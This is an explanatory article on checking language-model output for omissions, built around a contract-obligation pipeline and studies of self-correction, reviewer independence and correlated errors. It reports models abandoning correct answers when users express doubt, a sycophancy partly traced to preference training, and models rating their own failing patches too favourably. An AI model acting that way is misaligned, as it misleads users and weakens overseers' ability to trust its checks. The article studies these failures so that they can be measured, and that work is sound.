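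Two further tests help locate the difficulty. In the first, Chen and colleagues asked three Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters for a Python function that implements the rule, then ran it on the words. The scores were between 0.978 and 0.999, which shows that the models could state the rule, though the prompt contained it. In the second, the model went through the list and answered yes or no for every word in a single reply. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.714 this way, almost the same as the 0.718 it got from separate calls in that test and far above the 0.483 it got for a free list. Smaller models gained less, but for the largest one, most of the loss seems to come from being free to skip a candidate without mentioning it.

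The wording of a verification prompt matters because the same model can be asked to list what is missing ("Which obligations does this list lack?") or to judge a single clause ("Does clause 14 state an obligation, and is it on the list?"), and it can answer both.

The ordering doesn't hold for every kind of judgment. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis in which models were better at writing test assertions than at judging whether assertions were correct. This may be because writing one assertion is a much smaller job than producing a complete set.

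### Planting errors in a correct list

Chen and colleagues also tested review directly by planting errors in correct lists of synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. They added two wrong words to some lists, removed two correct words from others, and left the rest unchanged. The reviewer saw each list and its intended meaning, and replied with words to remove and words to add.

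Qwen2.5-7B caught 71% of the wrong words but only 10% of the missing ones. Qwen2.5-72B recovered 37.5% of the missing words, but it also suggested adding an average of 5.5 unnecessary words to each intact list. Some of these words may have been good synonyms, because WordNet is incomplete.

To remove that doubt, they repeated the review with GPT-5.1 on 114 of the word lists with simple rules. The reviewer could see all 15 candidates, so it only had to go through them to find a missing word.

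| | Wrong words added | Right words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 0.943 | 0.636 |
| False-alarm rate on intact lists | 0.640 | 0.544 |
| Difference | +0.303 | +0.092 |
| 95% interval for the difference | 0.215 to 0.395 | −0.013 to 0.197 |

GPT-5.1 detected missing words at a rate of 0.636, but it also proposed additions to 54% of the lists that needed none. The difference between the two rates is 0.092, and its interval includes zero. On synonyms the difference was −0.273, because the model proposed additions to 84% of intact lists. The instruction to critique and repair the list may have encouraged it to change something.

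Subtracting the false-alarm rate, which leaves +0.09, probably understates how well GPT-5.1 found missing words. A missing word counts as detected only if the reviewer adds that specific word, but any addition to an intact list seems to count as a false alarm. A reviewer that added words at random would rarely add the right one. The raw detection rate was still much higher for wrong words than for missing ones.

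For a gate, the false alarms are the more serious problem. If the program stops the pipeline whenever the reviewer proposes an addition, then by these figures it would stop on at least 64% of incomplete lists and 54% of complete ones. A developer who got such results would probably turn the gate off, since keeping it would require another step to examine each proposed addition.

Keeping only the part of the review that works, by letting the reviewer remove entries but not add them, raises precision if the reviewer is right. It can't raise recall, and every real entry that the reviewer wrongly removes becomes a new omission. Chen and colleagues saw a pattern like this in a system that wrote school test questions with answer keys. An automated grader attributed 316 answer-key errors to a missing correct answer and 33 to the inclusion of a wrong one. Over successive rounds of review, wrong inclusions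 fell and omissions rose. The ratio of roughly ten to one is only a rough indication, since the grader repeated its own failing verdict on questions of this type just 25% of the time.

### Can judging repair enumerating?

If models are better at judging items than at listing them, a developer might have the model propose many candidates and then judge each one. Chen and colleagues registered a prediction that this would close the gap. They had the model generate ten lists, using a setting that makes its output more varied. They then merged the lists and had the same model accept or reject each candidate in a separate call.

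The prediction failed. The repaired lists scored lower than a single list for three of the four Qwen models, and only slightly higher for the 14B model (0.207 against 0.192). The merged lists contained only 42% to 55% of the correct words, and judging cannot restore a word missing from all ten lists. The judging was also weak. With Qwen2.5-72B, it raised precision from 0.045 to 0.094, so over 90% of the accepted words were still wrong according to the answer key. The model had judged much better when the researchers supplied the candidates. Its own proposals were mostly near misses, which are harder to reject.

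The paper labels this as a test on the 15-word lists, but the scores fit the synonym task much better. On the word lists, merging just eight samples from the 72B model found 80% of the correct words. If the test did use synonyms, the model had to recall every candidate from memory and had no text to check it against. The clinical pipeline of Gero and colleagues successfully pruned its own additions, but it had a passage from the patient's record for each one. The failed repair is therefore stronger evidence about lists that a model produces from memory than about lists that it extracts from a document.

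### What changes when the model can reason?

All the results from Chen and colleagues so far concern single-pass answers, and their own follow-up shows that this matters a great deal. They turned on reasoning at low effort for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 and repeated two of the experiments:

| Task | Model | Gap without reasoning | Gap with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that fit a rule | GPT-5.1 | +0.259 | +0.008 |
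| Words that fit a rule | Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.080 | +0.035 |
| Test suites | GPT-5.1 | +0.309 | +0.441 |
| Test suites | Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.274 | +0.096 |

With reasoning, GPT-5.1's enumerating score on the word lists rose from 0.673 to 0.976, and the gap nearly disappeared. This is probably because reasoning lets the model apply the rule to each word in turn before it writes the final list, which turns one enumeration into 15 judgments. The result is strong evidence that models are able to produce complete sets. A developer who uses a current model with reasoning may never see the gap on a task like this.

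A test suite implicitly defines a set of acceptable programs, the ones that pass its checks. The model wrote each suite from a description of what the program should do, and a good suite would accept every correct solution. Reasoning clearly helped Claude Opus 4.8 but left a gap. It didn't help GPT-5.1, whose gap grew with reasoning, but the intervals overlap, so the apparent harm may be noise. The comparison covers only 80 problems.

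Test suites are also an odd example of omission. Chen and colleagues examined 164 suites written by Qwen2.5-14B and found that 115 ran properly but rejected a correct reference solution because they tested for the wrong behaviour. One suite required an error for malformed input that the description never mentioned. The fault in that suite is a commission, because it adds a wrong requirement. It leads to an omission only in the set of programs that the suite accepts, which leaves out correct ones. Discarding every suite that rejects a known-correct program removes most such faults, but this requires having a correct program. These results show that the model's reasoning is less reliable when it must work out the requirements from a description, but they provide little evidence about how well it finds missing items.

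For a pipeline, then, a lot depends on whether a short rule defines the required items. If the memo must mention every clause that contains a date, there's no good reason to ask a model what is missing. The model or the developer can write the rule, and code will apply it to every clause the same way. Reasoning would probably work too, but it takes more compute.

No short rule picks out the obligations in a contract. A search for "shall" and "must" would find many of them, but would miss "the Supplier is responsible for keeping records" and wrongly include "this agreement shall be governed by English law". But all the candidate clauses are in the text, so a model can judge each one in turn. The word-list results suggest that requiring an answer for every clause would catch some of the obligations a model misses when asked an open question. Chen and colleagues didn't test this on documents,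 though, and judging a clause is much harder than spotting a double letter.

The hardest case is a task whose candidates aren't in any source, such as listing every risk that a contract fails to address, so neither code nor the model has a text to go through. The synonym task comes closest to this, and reviewers did worst at finding missing items there, though Chen and colleagues didn't test it with reasoning. For tasks like these, an empty reply to "did you miss anything?" is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

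## How well can a model check its own work?

The simplest checker for the contract pipeline is the model that wrote the list. To correct the list, the model has to recognize that something is wrong, find the fault, and fix it without damaging the rest. It can succeed at one of these steps and fail at the next. For example, it may reply that the list of 16 obligations is incomplete but not name a missing one. Or it may find the missing breach-reporting clause but change a 30-day payment period to 60 days while adding the clause to the list.

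Finding an omission nearly fixes it, because naming the missing obligation supplies the new entry. But research on self-checking mostly studies wrong answers to maths problems and exam questions, where researchers can use an answer key to tell whether the check helped. These experiments show how a model behaves when prompted to reconsider, and how often it abandons a correct answer. They can't show whether it would notice a missing item, because an answer like "C" has no items to leave out.

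### How an answer key inflated early results

The argument for self-checking is that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Finding the two factors of 8,633 takes a while, but multiplying 89 by 97 to confirm them is quick. *Self-Refine* (Madaan et al., 2023), the best-known early method, has one model write a draft, then criticise and revise it in a loop. Checking that nothing is missing may not be easier than producing the draft, because it means going through the whole contract again.

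Huang and colleagues (2023) objected that some of the reported gains on reasoning problems didn't come from self-correction. One problem, according to *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral* (Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2024), was the use of "oracle labels", which tell the model whether its answer matches the answer key.

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the loop stops as soon as an answer matches the key. The model then revises only the 40 wrong answers. If it fixes 10 of them, the score rises to 70, and no revision can lower it. Without the key, the model reconsiders all 100 answers. If it fixes the same 10 but makes 12 right answers wrong, the score falls to 58.

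So the answer key detects the errors and prevents the damage, and the experiment measures only repair. It may not measure even that, because on a test with four options per question, random guessing without repeats will reach 100% within four tries. The contract pipeline would get the same help only if its gate had already been given the correct number of obligations, 20.

In 2024, Kamoi and colleagues examined when self-correction works. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) lists them and Huang and colleagues among those who showed that self-correction is limited without external verification.

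Liu and colleagues ran their own tests without oracle labels, on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.2 3B. When the first prompt told Gemini to answer school maths problems without showing any working, its accuracy rose from 37.3% to 88.1% after it reflected on its first answers. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning from the start, Gemini scored 93.1% with no reflection. A developer who tests a second pass on contracts should likewise compare it with the best available first pass, such as extraction from a few clauses at a time.

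Liu and colleagues also found that set-ups that led a model to change more wrong answers usually led it to change more right ones too. The correlation was strong, which suggests that the models couldn't reliably tell right answers from wrong ones.

Reflection worked better when the fault was visible in the text. When OpenAI's model reviewed its own translations from French, it withdrew 75.8% of the translations of offensive sentences and kept 97.8% of the translations of harmless ones. Offensive language, like the imaginary insurance duty, is present in the text being checked, while a missing clause is not.

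### Counting right answers turned wrong

A self-check can fix wrong answers and still lower accuracy. Let *p* be the share of first answers that are right, *c* the share of wrong answers that the check fixes, and *d* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × c − p × d

The check improves accuracy only if c/d is greater than p/(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that are right before the check, c is the share of wrong answers it fixes, and d is the share of right answers it spoils. If the model is right half the time, the check has to fix wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, that rate has to be more than nine times as high. A careless self-check can therefore lower a better model's accuracy more, because the model has more right answers to spoil.

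In an early study, *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) had ten models answer classification questions and then challenged each answer with a phrase such as "Are you sure?". GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and only 10.4% of its right ones, so it could partly tell them apart. But about 88% of its initial answers were right, so by a rough calculation it changed about nine right answers and three or four wrong ones per hundred questions, and some of those wrong answers presumably became different wrong answers. Its accuracy fell by 6.4 points. Across all ten models, 46% of answers changed and accuracy dropped by an average of 17%.

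Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, repeated the exercise with newer models on 200 maths and reasoning questions. They tried "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!" separately after the same first answer:

| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": spoiled / fixed | "You are wrong!": spoiled / fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 / 7 | 14 / 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 / 10 | 93 / 11 |
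| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 / 6 | 30 / 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 / 12 | 14 / 18 |

When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 changed more than half of its right answers to wrong ones and fixed only 9% of its wrong ones, which halved its accuracy. The same question slightly improved the accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro, which fixed 23% of its wrong answers and changed about 1% of its right ones to wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was steady under that question but abandoned 93 right answers when told outright that it was wrong.

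These models date from 2025, and 200 questions is a small sample, so the rankings may not hold for current models. The differences are too large to be noise, though, and the first-round scores would not have predicted them. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 started only two answers apart. A developer has to count both kinds of change with their own model and prompt, on examples with known answers.

In the contract pipeline, a second pass can fix the list by recovering missed obligations, but it can also damage the list by adding false ones. If the pass can rewrite the list, it can also remove or alter real obligations.

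### Why a doubting question moves the answer

Laban and colleagues also varied the wording of the challenge. "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by an average of 8.1 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9. With the second wording, models changed 54.4% of their right answers, up from 24.8%, and 68.9% of their wrong answers, up from 36.4%. Both shares rose by about 30 points, so the added doubt mostly made the models change more answers, right or wrong, and hardly helped them pick out the wrong ones.

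One possible explanation is that models learn to back down during training. Developers tune them on human preferences, and Saadat and Nemzer cite research by Sharma and colleagues in which people and automated reward models sometimes preferred an agreeable wrong answer to a right one. But this can't fully explain the behavior, because GPT-5.2 backed down far more often after a mild question than after a flat contradiction.

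People also tend to ask "are you sure?" when they have seen a problem, so a model is often right to treat the question as a hint that something is wrong. But a pipeline sends the same words after every list, whether or not anything is missing. The wording therefore gives no evidence about a particular list, and any hint that items are missing is wrong for every complete one. GraphRAG's message that "MANY entities were missed" is an extreme case.

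Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, measured how much such hints matter by adding a short note to the prompt naming a wrong option. Without the note, Qwen3.5-27B got almost none of the questions wrong. Attributing the note to an authority instead of another participant raised the error rate by 10 to 27 points, and so did replacing "I think the answer is probably" with a plain assertion. Whether the authority was a professor or the session's organiser made almost no difference.

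The note's position also mattered. A bare claim did the most harm when placed just before the model's answer, with 21.7% of answers wrong. A claim with a false argument attached did the most harm when placed before the question, with 67.2% wrong. The result comes from one model and one type of question. Ni cites other work in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of this model's right answers but under 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

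A model may also change its answer when nobody expresses doubt. Nikeghbal and colleagues had models write arguments for wrong options, then showed these to models that had just answered the question correctly. They told the models only that the reasoning supported another choice. With reasoning modes off, models abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama-3.1-8B) of their right answers, and GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%. Because the experiment started only from right answers, it didn't measure how often a good argument would have fixed a wrong one. But it suggests that asking a model to argue that the list is incomplete before it gives a verdict could lead it to report omissions that aren't there.

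Neutral wording is an inconsistent remedy. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to "critically reflect" on its answers to medical exam questions, its accuracy rose from 62.1% to 63.7%, but the same wording lowered Gemini's accuracy from 55.6% to 43.4%. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell to 52.5% when they instead asked it to verify whether its original answer was wrong. Huang and colleagues had used a more balanced prompt, telling the model to assume that its answer "could be either correct or incorrect".

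For the contract, that approach might lead to the prompt "Compare the list with the contract and name any obligation that is absent. The list may already be complete." This at least doesn't presuppose a gap, as "What did you miss?" does. But the model may find fewer real omissions, because a prompt that makes a model more likely to object can raise both its detection rate and its false-alarm rate. These experiments used questions with one right answer, so they don't show what the trade-off would be for a list.

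### Does it matter who wrote the text?

A model sometimes corrects an error in a user's message but not the same error in its own reply. Tsui (2025) tested this in *Self-Correction Bench* by planting identical errors in both places. In one example, the question was 1 + 1 and the planted answer was 3. The model corrected the answer to 2 when it was in the user's message, but ended its own reply without correcting it when it was there.

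Tsui defines the blind spot as follows:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A value of 0% means that the model corrects an error equally well in its own reply and in a user's message, and 100% means that it never corrects the error in its own reply. The average was 64.5% over 14 open models without reasoning, on tests ranging from trivial sums to multi-step maths. The models could correct the error in a user's message, so they had the necessary knowledge but didn't use it on their own replies.

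Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by an average of 89.3%. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of the planted errors, and adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%. With reasoning on, it recovered from 84.3%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. Tsui traces the difference to training data. A typical example in ordinary fine-tuning sets has no correction words such as "wait" or "however", while examples written by reasoning models contain dozens. Fine-tuning one small model on 5,306 such examples cut its blind spot by 76%.

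The effect of "Wait" is impressive, but every item in the benchmark contains an error. A model that always reconsidered would do well on it, so the result doesn't measure how often "Wait" would turn a right answer into a wrong one.

The 64.5% figure doesn't apply directly to a pipeline, because the models in that test had to interrupt themselves without being asked to check anything. A verification prompt asks for a check, and if the check runs in a new call, the list is normally in the user's message. This setup already avoids much of the blind spot. But when Tsui collected errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's text, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Some of the missed errors may come from a lack of knowledge, which moving the text to another role can't supply, though Tsui's figures can't show how many.

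Ni's second experiment complicates the idea that authorship is what matters, because it suggests that seeing a worked argument makes a model more likely to keep its conclusion, whoever wrote it. Ni gave the model a note that named the right answer. The note corrected 80% of wrong first answers, but only 23% when the prompt first repeated the model's answer and reasoning. Repeating them protected right answers from wrong notes in much the same way. It made little difference whether the prompt presented the worked answer as the model's own or as another participant's.

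Nikeghbal and colleagues found that models abandoned right answers more often when told that they had written the opposing argument in an earlier session. The share of right answers abandoned rose by 7.1 points on average, and by 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B. In Ni's replays, by contrast, labelling an argument as the model's own made little difference.

Tsui measured whether a model corrects itself unprompted, Ni whether an earlier answer makes it resist advice, and Nikeghbal and colleagues whether it gives in to a new argument. Ni's replay seems the most relevant to checking a list of obligations, because a self-check in the same conversation leaves the model's earlier reasoning in view. If the model dismissed the record-keeping clause as "just background" during extraction, that remark will still be in the conversation when the program prompts it to look for omissions. Fresh-context review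 avoids this by giving a new call only the contract and the list.

### A self-check as a confidence score

A pipeline can also use a self-check without letting the model revise its answer. The model estimates how likely its answer is to be right, and the gate accepts the answers it rates as likely and sends the rest to a person, so the model has to detect errors but not fix them.

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, asked whether a self-check is worth an extra call to the model. A model that picks an option on a multiple-choice test has already assigned a probability to every option, so a program can compute a confidence score from those probabilities without another call. Phalod compared two such scores with a self-check, which prompted the same model to judge whether its proposed answer was correct and used the probability of "True" as the score. One of the two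 scores adds up the log probabilities of the tokens in each option, and the other divides that sum by the option's length.

The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. ARC-Challenge contains difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

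| Model and test | Self-check | Summed probabilities | Averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.555 |
| Qwen-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0.593 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, ARC-Challenge | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.511 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, TruthfulQA | 0.363 | 0.503 | 0.562 |

On TruthfulQA, Qwen-7B's self-check did better than the averaged score but worse than the summed one, so comparing it only with the averaged score would have made the extra call look worthwhile. TinyLlama's self-check was worse than chance because it tended to assign higher confidence to wrong answers than to right ones. A gate that used it would tend to send right answers to a person for review and let wrong ones through.

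Even on ARC-Challenge, the self-check's advantage depended on how many answers the gate accepted. When the gate kept the most confident half of Qwen-7B's answers, 12.1% of them were wrong with the self-check and 14.8% with the summed score. When it kept 80%, 27.1% were wrong with the self-check and 23.5% with the summed score. Part of this difference may come from the answers themselves, because the summed score sometimes picks a different option. Phalod tested only models of up to eight billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about current large models.

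Phalod suggests that a model may recognise shaky reasoning yet miss a fluent falsehood, but warns that the two tests differ in too many ways to prove this. The idea extends fairly naturally to omissions. A model that skipped a clause in a long document might find it on a second look, but a model that didn't recognise the clause as an obligation will probably be confident that its list of obligations is complete.

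The word probabilities a model produces as it writes are even less useful here, because a missing obligation has no words on the list. At most, a program could read how likely the model was to end the list at that point. Phalod didn't test this.

### Rechecks that mostly confirm

Reasoning models already check their own work a lot before they answer. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to label four models' reasoning steps on maths problems. Reflective steps often made up around a third of the total. For Qwen3-8B, about 40% to 58% of those reflective steps rechecked an earlier result, and about 85% to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed it.

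The few rechecks that found an error were still useful. When Long and colleagues interrupted every recheck they detected and told the model to move on, the reasoning became 11% to 13% shorter, but accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 to 2.5 points, depending on the model. Similarly, a gate that passes nine lists out of ten may still be useful, depending on how much harm the tenth would have caused.

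They then tried to skip only the pointless rechecks. Their program looks up the 30 most similar rechecks from earlier problems and interrupts the model if more than 80% of those changed nothing. This shortened the reasoning by about 8% to 9% on average. Accuracy rose by about half a point for two models and fell by 0.9 points for the third, DeepSeek-7B. (The abstract claims savings of up to 20.3% with accuracy maintained, but in the results that figure belongs to suppressing every recheck, which lowered accuracy. The selective method saved at most 16.8%.)

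Long and colleagues define a recheck as a test of something the model has already written. That includes recalculating a sum, but not looking for a case the model never considered. A model can therefore write "let me verify" many times in its reasoning and still miss an omission. For example, if it lists 16 obligations from the contract and rechecks each one twice, it still has not looked for a seventeenth.

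### Can training improve the check?

Models usually get their practice at producing answers, so a weak self-check may partly reflect a lack of training. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained small Qwen models on maths in two ways. One version earned a reward for solving problems. The other earned a reward only for judging correctly whether its own solutions were right, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions in each batch. The researchers then had both judge solutions by a different model:

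| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training the smallest model to solve problems barely improved its judgment, while training it to judge added nearly 17 points. This supports the paper's claim that getting better at answering doesn't make a model better at checking. The claim looks much weaker at seven billion parameters, where the two kinds of training had almost the same effect. We don't know whether the gap would return in a far larger model. An accuracy of 69.5% is also still low for a check that has to run without supervision.

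Training the models to judge also helped them solve problems. The seven-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 38.4% across six maths tests, against 38.9% for the version trained to solve problems, and used about a quarter as many tokens. The authors attribute the reduction to less unproductive rechecking.

After the smallest model had trained as a judge, adding self-checks to a vote among several answers raised its accuracy by only 0 to 3.4 points. The largest gain, from 3.3% to 6.7%, was one extra correct answer on a 30-problem competition. Before the training, adding self-checks to the vote had lowered the model's accuracy on another test from 14.3% to 10.7%.

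This training rewards the model for judging an answer that is present, so it may do little to help the model catch omissions. A developer could adapt it by deleting some entries from lists that lawyers have confirmed as complete, then rewarding the model for naming exactly those entries. The training data would also need some complete lists, because a model trained only on incomplete ones would learn that something is always missing.

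## How much does an independent checker add?

A second checker helps the contract pipeline only if it finds obligations that the first call missed. That depends on how good the checker is, and also on whether it tends to overlook the same clauses:

share still missing = (share the producer misses) × (share of those that the checker also misses)

The first call misses 4 of the 20 obligations, or 20%. Suppose a checker reads the contract and misses 30% of all obligations, independently of which ones the producer missed. It then misses 30% of the four, which leaves an average of 1.2 obligations missing, or 6% of the total. Suppose another checker also misses 30% of all obligations, but has trouble with the same long narrative clauses as the producer and misses 70% of the four. This leaves an average of 2.8 missing, or 14%.

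Both checkers have a recall of 70%, so measuring each one alone wouldn't reveal the difference between them. The overlapping checker misses 2.8 of the four obligations the producer missed and 3.2 of the other 16, or six of 20 in total, the same as the independent checker. An independent checker could miss 69% of all obligations and still leave slightly fewer missing than the overlapping one does.

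In practice, independence comes in degrees:

| Checker | What it still shares with the producer |
|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | Its training, the contract, the list, and everything it wrote while extracting |
| Same model, new call | Its training and the contract, plus the list if the prompt includes it |
| Another model | The contract, the list if the prompt includes it, and probably much of the training data |
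| Code that runs something, or an outside record | Little, but the record has gaps of its own |
| A person | The contract, and the list if the person reads it first |

### Does a new conversation help?

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, compared the top two rows of this table directly. The experiment used 30 pieces of code, technical documentation and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Song planted five errors in each, one of which was an important omission, and had the same model review them in four ways:

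| Review | What the reviewer saw | F1 | Planted omissions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | Full history | 27.1% | 20% |
| Same conversation, second pass | Full history and the first review | 21.7% | 14% |
| New call with the task | The original prompt and the text | 23.8% | 13% |
| New call | The text only | 28.6% | 19% |

In the paper's first version, Song claimed that reviewing in a new call beat all three alternatives. Song later found that 92% of the findings in one same-conversation run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, and so could not confirm that they came from the model. After Song excluded that run, the advantage over a single review in the same conversation was no longer significant (p = 0.26). Song still claims that a second look works better in a new call than in the old conversation, but language may have affected this comparison,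 because the model reviewed in English in the new calls and in Korean in the old conversation.

The new call did no better at finding omissions than a single review in the same conversation. It found slightly more than the second pass, about 17 compared with 13, out of 90 chances each. The reviewers had no source document to compare the text with and had to work out from general knowledge what a tutorial should contain, so we can't infer from these low rates how often a reviewer with the contract would find the breach-reporting clause.

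A new call has a clearer advantage when the model has to judge whether something is right. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) had models write patches for software problems and rate each one from 0 to 10, then tested which patches worked. When the patch appeared in a user's message in a new context, the ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's own previous turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in the same reply. Ratings rose most for failing patches, which are the ones a checker most needs to catch.

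Telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect by itself. The patch's place in the conversation did matter, which fits Tsui's finding that models correct errors in a user's message more readily than errors in their own reply. A patch can fail because it omits a necessary change, but the AUROC combines every kind of failure, so it doesn't show whether a new context helps with omissions in particular.

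Moving a check to a new call often changes the instructions too, and the new instructions may account for some of the improvement. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) separated the two effects on image questions by comparing two versions of a pipeline. In both, one call reported what was in the picture and another made the decision, but only one version hid the accompanying text from the reporting call. For several models, splitting the task into stages produced a substantial share of the improvement. Hiding the text added the most for GPT-5.1 and less for four other models, and it made Kimi-K2.5 perform worse.

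A new call uses relatively few tokens. Song estimates about 5,000 for a review, compared with more than 50,000 for a typical working session, though a long contract would add to the review's total.

### Hiding the draft from the checker

A new call can still defer to the list if the list is in the prompt. Chain-of-Verification, a method from Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, avoids this by hiding the draft during part of the check. The same model does all four steps:

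1. It writes a draft answer.
2. It reads the draft and plans questions that would test the facts in it.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It writes a final answer in light of the results.

In the paper's example, the model lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it answers Chicago, and the final list leaves her out.

The variants differ mainly in what the model's prompt contains at step 3. In the joint version, a single prompt that includes the draft produces the questions and their answers. The two-step version answers the questions in a new prompt without the draft. The factored version gives each question its own prompt, so the answers can't influence one another either. The factor+revise version adds a call that compares each answer with the draft before the rewrite.

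Dhuliawala and colleagues tested these on Llama 65B. Two of the tasks asked for lists, drawn from Wikidata and from Wikipedia categories, and another asked for short biographies, which an automated fact-checker scored out of 100:

| Version | Wikidata: precision | Wikidata: correct entries per list | Categories: precision | Biographies: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 55.9 |
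| Joint | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.21 | not tested |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 63.7 |
| Factor+revise | not tested | not tested | not tested | 71.4 |

Hiding the draft helped on every task, even though the model was the same throughout. Dhuliawala and colleagues think a model tends to repeat its own false statement when that statement is in its context. The model answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly, although only about 17% of the entries in its Wikidata lists were right.

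However, the method made omissions worse on the Wikidata lists. The number of correct entries per list fell by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38, although a typical question had around 600 known answers. The verification questions all come from the draft, so none of them is about a politician the draft left out. The check can therefore remove wrong names, and sometimes removes right ones, but it has no good way to find missing ones.

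Recall did rise on a different task, from 0.38 to 0.46 with the factored version. Each question in that task, such as who invented the printing press and in what year, had a few short answers. Correcting a wrong year also supplies the missing right one, which may explain the gain. Similarly, if the list gave the contract's payment period as 60 days, a question about that period, answered from the contract alone, would restore the 30-day obligation. But the list has no entry about breaches, so the model would never write a question about them.

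*SelfCheck* (Miao, Teh and Rainforth, 2023) used a similar idea to check maths solutions. For each step of a solution, the model identifies the step's goal and the earlier steps it depends on. A new call then redoes the step from that information without seeing the original, and another call compares the two versions. In one example, the original solution turns 6x = x² + y² into a circle of radius 3/2. The new call gets a radius of 3, so the comparison reveals the error.

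Miao and colleagues compared this with simpler prompts on 100 questions, using GPT-3.5. Accuracy here is the average of the rates at which the check recognised right and wrong solutions, so guessing scores 50%:

| Check | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge the whole solution at once | 55.0% |
| Judge each step with everything before it | 57.2% |
| Judge each step with only the relevant information | 63.1% |
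| Redo each step and compare | 66.7% |

Hiding the original step accounts for only part of the improvement. Picking out the relevant information added about six points, and redoing the step instead of judging it added fewer than four, which is a small difference on 100 questions.

To find omissions this way, the model would have to redo the whole list, because a missing obligation has no entry to redo. The pipeline could run a second extraction without showing the model the first list, then use code to find entries that appear only in the second. Unlike gleaning, this keeps the model from deferring to the first list, but the same model may well skip the same clauses again. Neither paper tested this on omissions.

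### Do different models make different mistakes?

Miao and colleagues also changed the checker while keeping the method fixed. GPT-4 produced two answers to each of 500 questions from each of three maths tests, and either GPT-4 or the weaker GPT-3.5 checked them. The checks then determined how much weight each answer got in a vote:

| Test | No check | GPT-4 checks | GPT-3.5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
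| GSM8K (school maths) | 87.1% | 86.9% | 88.1% |
| MathQA | 78.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 47.9% | 51.3% | 48.9% |

On school maths, GPT-4 gained nothing from checking its own work but gained a point when the weaker GPT-3.5 checked it. Miao and colleagues suggest this is because the two models' errors were less correlated. On competition problems, GPT-4 was the better checker, probably because GPT-3.5 couldn't solve enough of them to be useful. The gains are small, but they show that a checker can help without being better than the producer.

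When two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs that both answered wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

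Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 2 points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. These figures are adjusted for accuracy and, on the second leaderboard, for features such as a shared architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Switching vendors therefore seems to add some independence, but not a lot, and a developer who picks the two strongest models available may get less.

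These percentages can't go straight into the contract arithmetic. A wrong answer can take several forms, while an obligation is either on the list or not. A more suitable measure is error consistency, which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended to take account of different wrong answers and of the models' probabilities. The basic version compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

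consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For the contract, a producer that finds 80% of the obligations and an independent checker that finds 70% should both find 56% and both miss 6%, so they should agree on 62%. The overlapping checker agrees with the producer on 78%, since both find 64% and both miss 14%. Its consistency is (0.78 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.42, compared with zero for the independent checker. A developer who has some contracts with complete lists of obligations can compute this for any two models.

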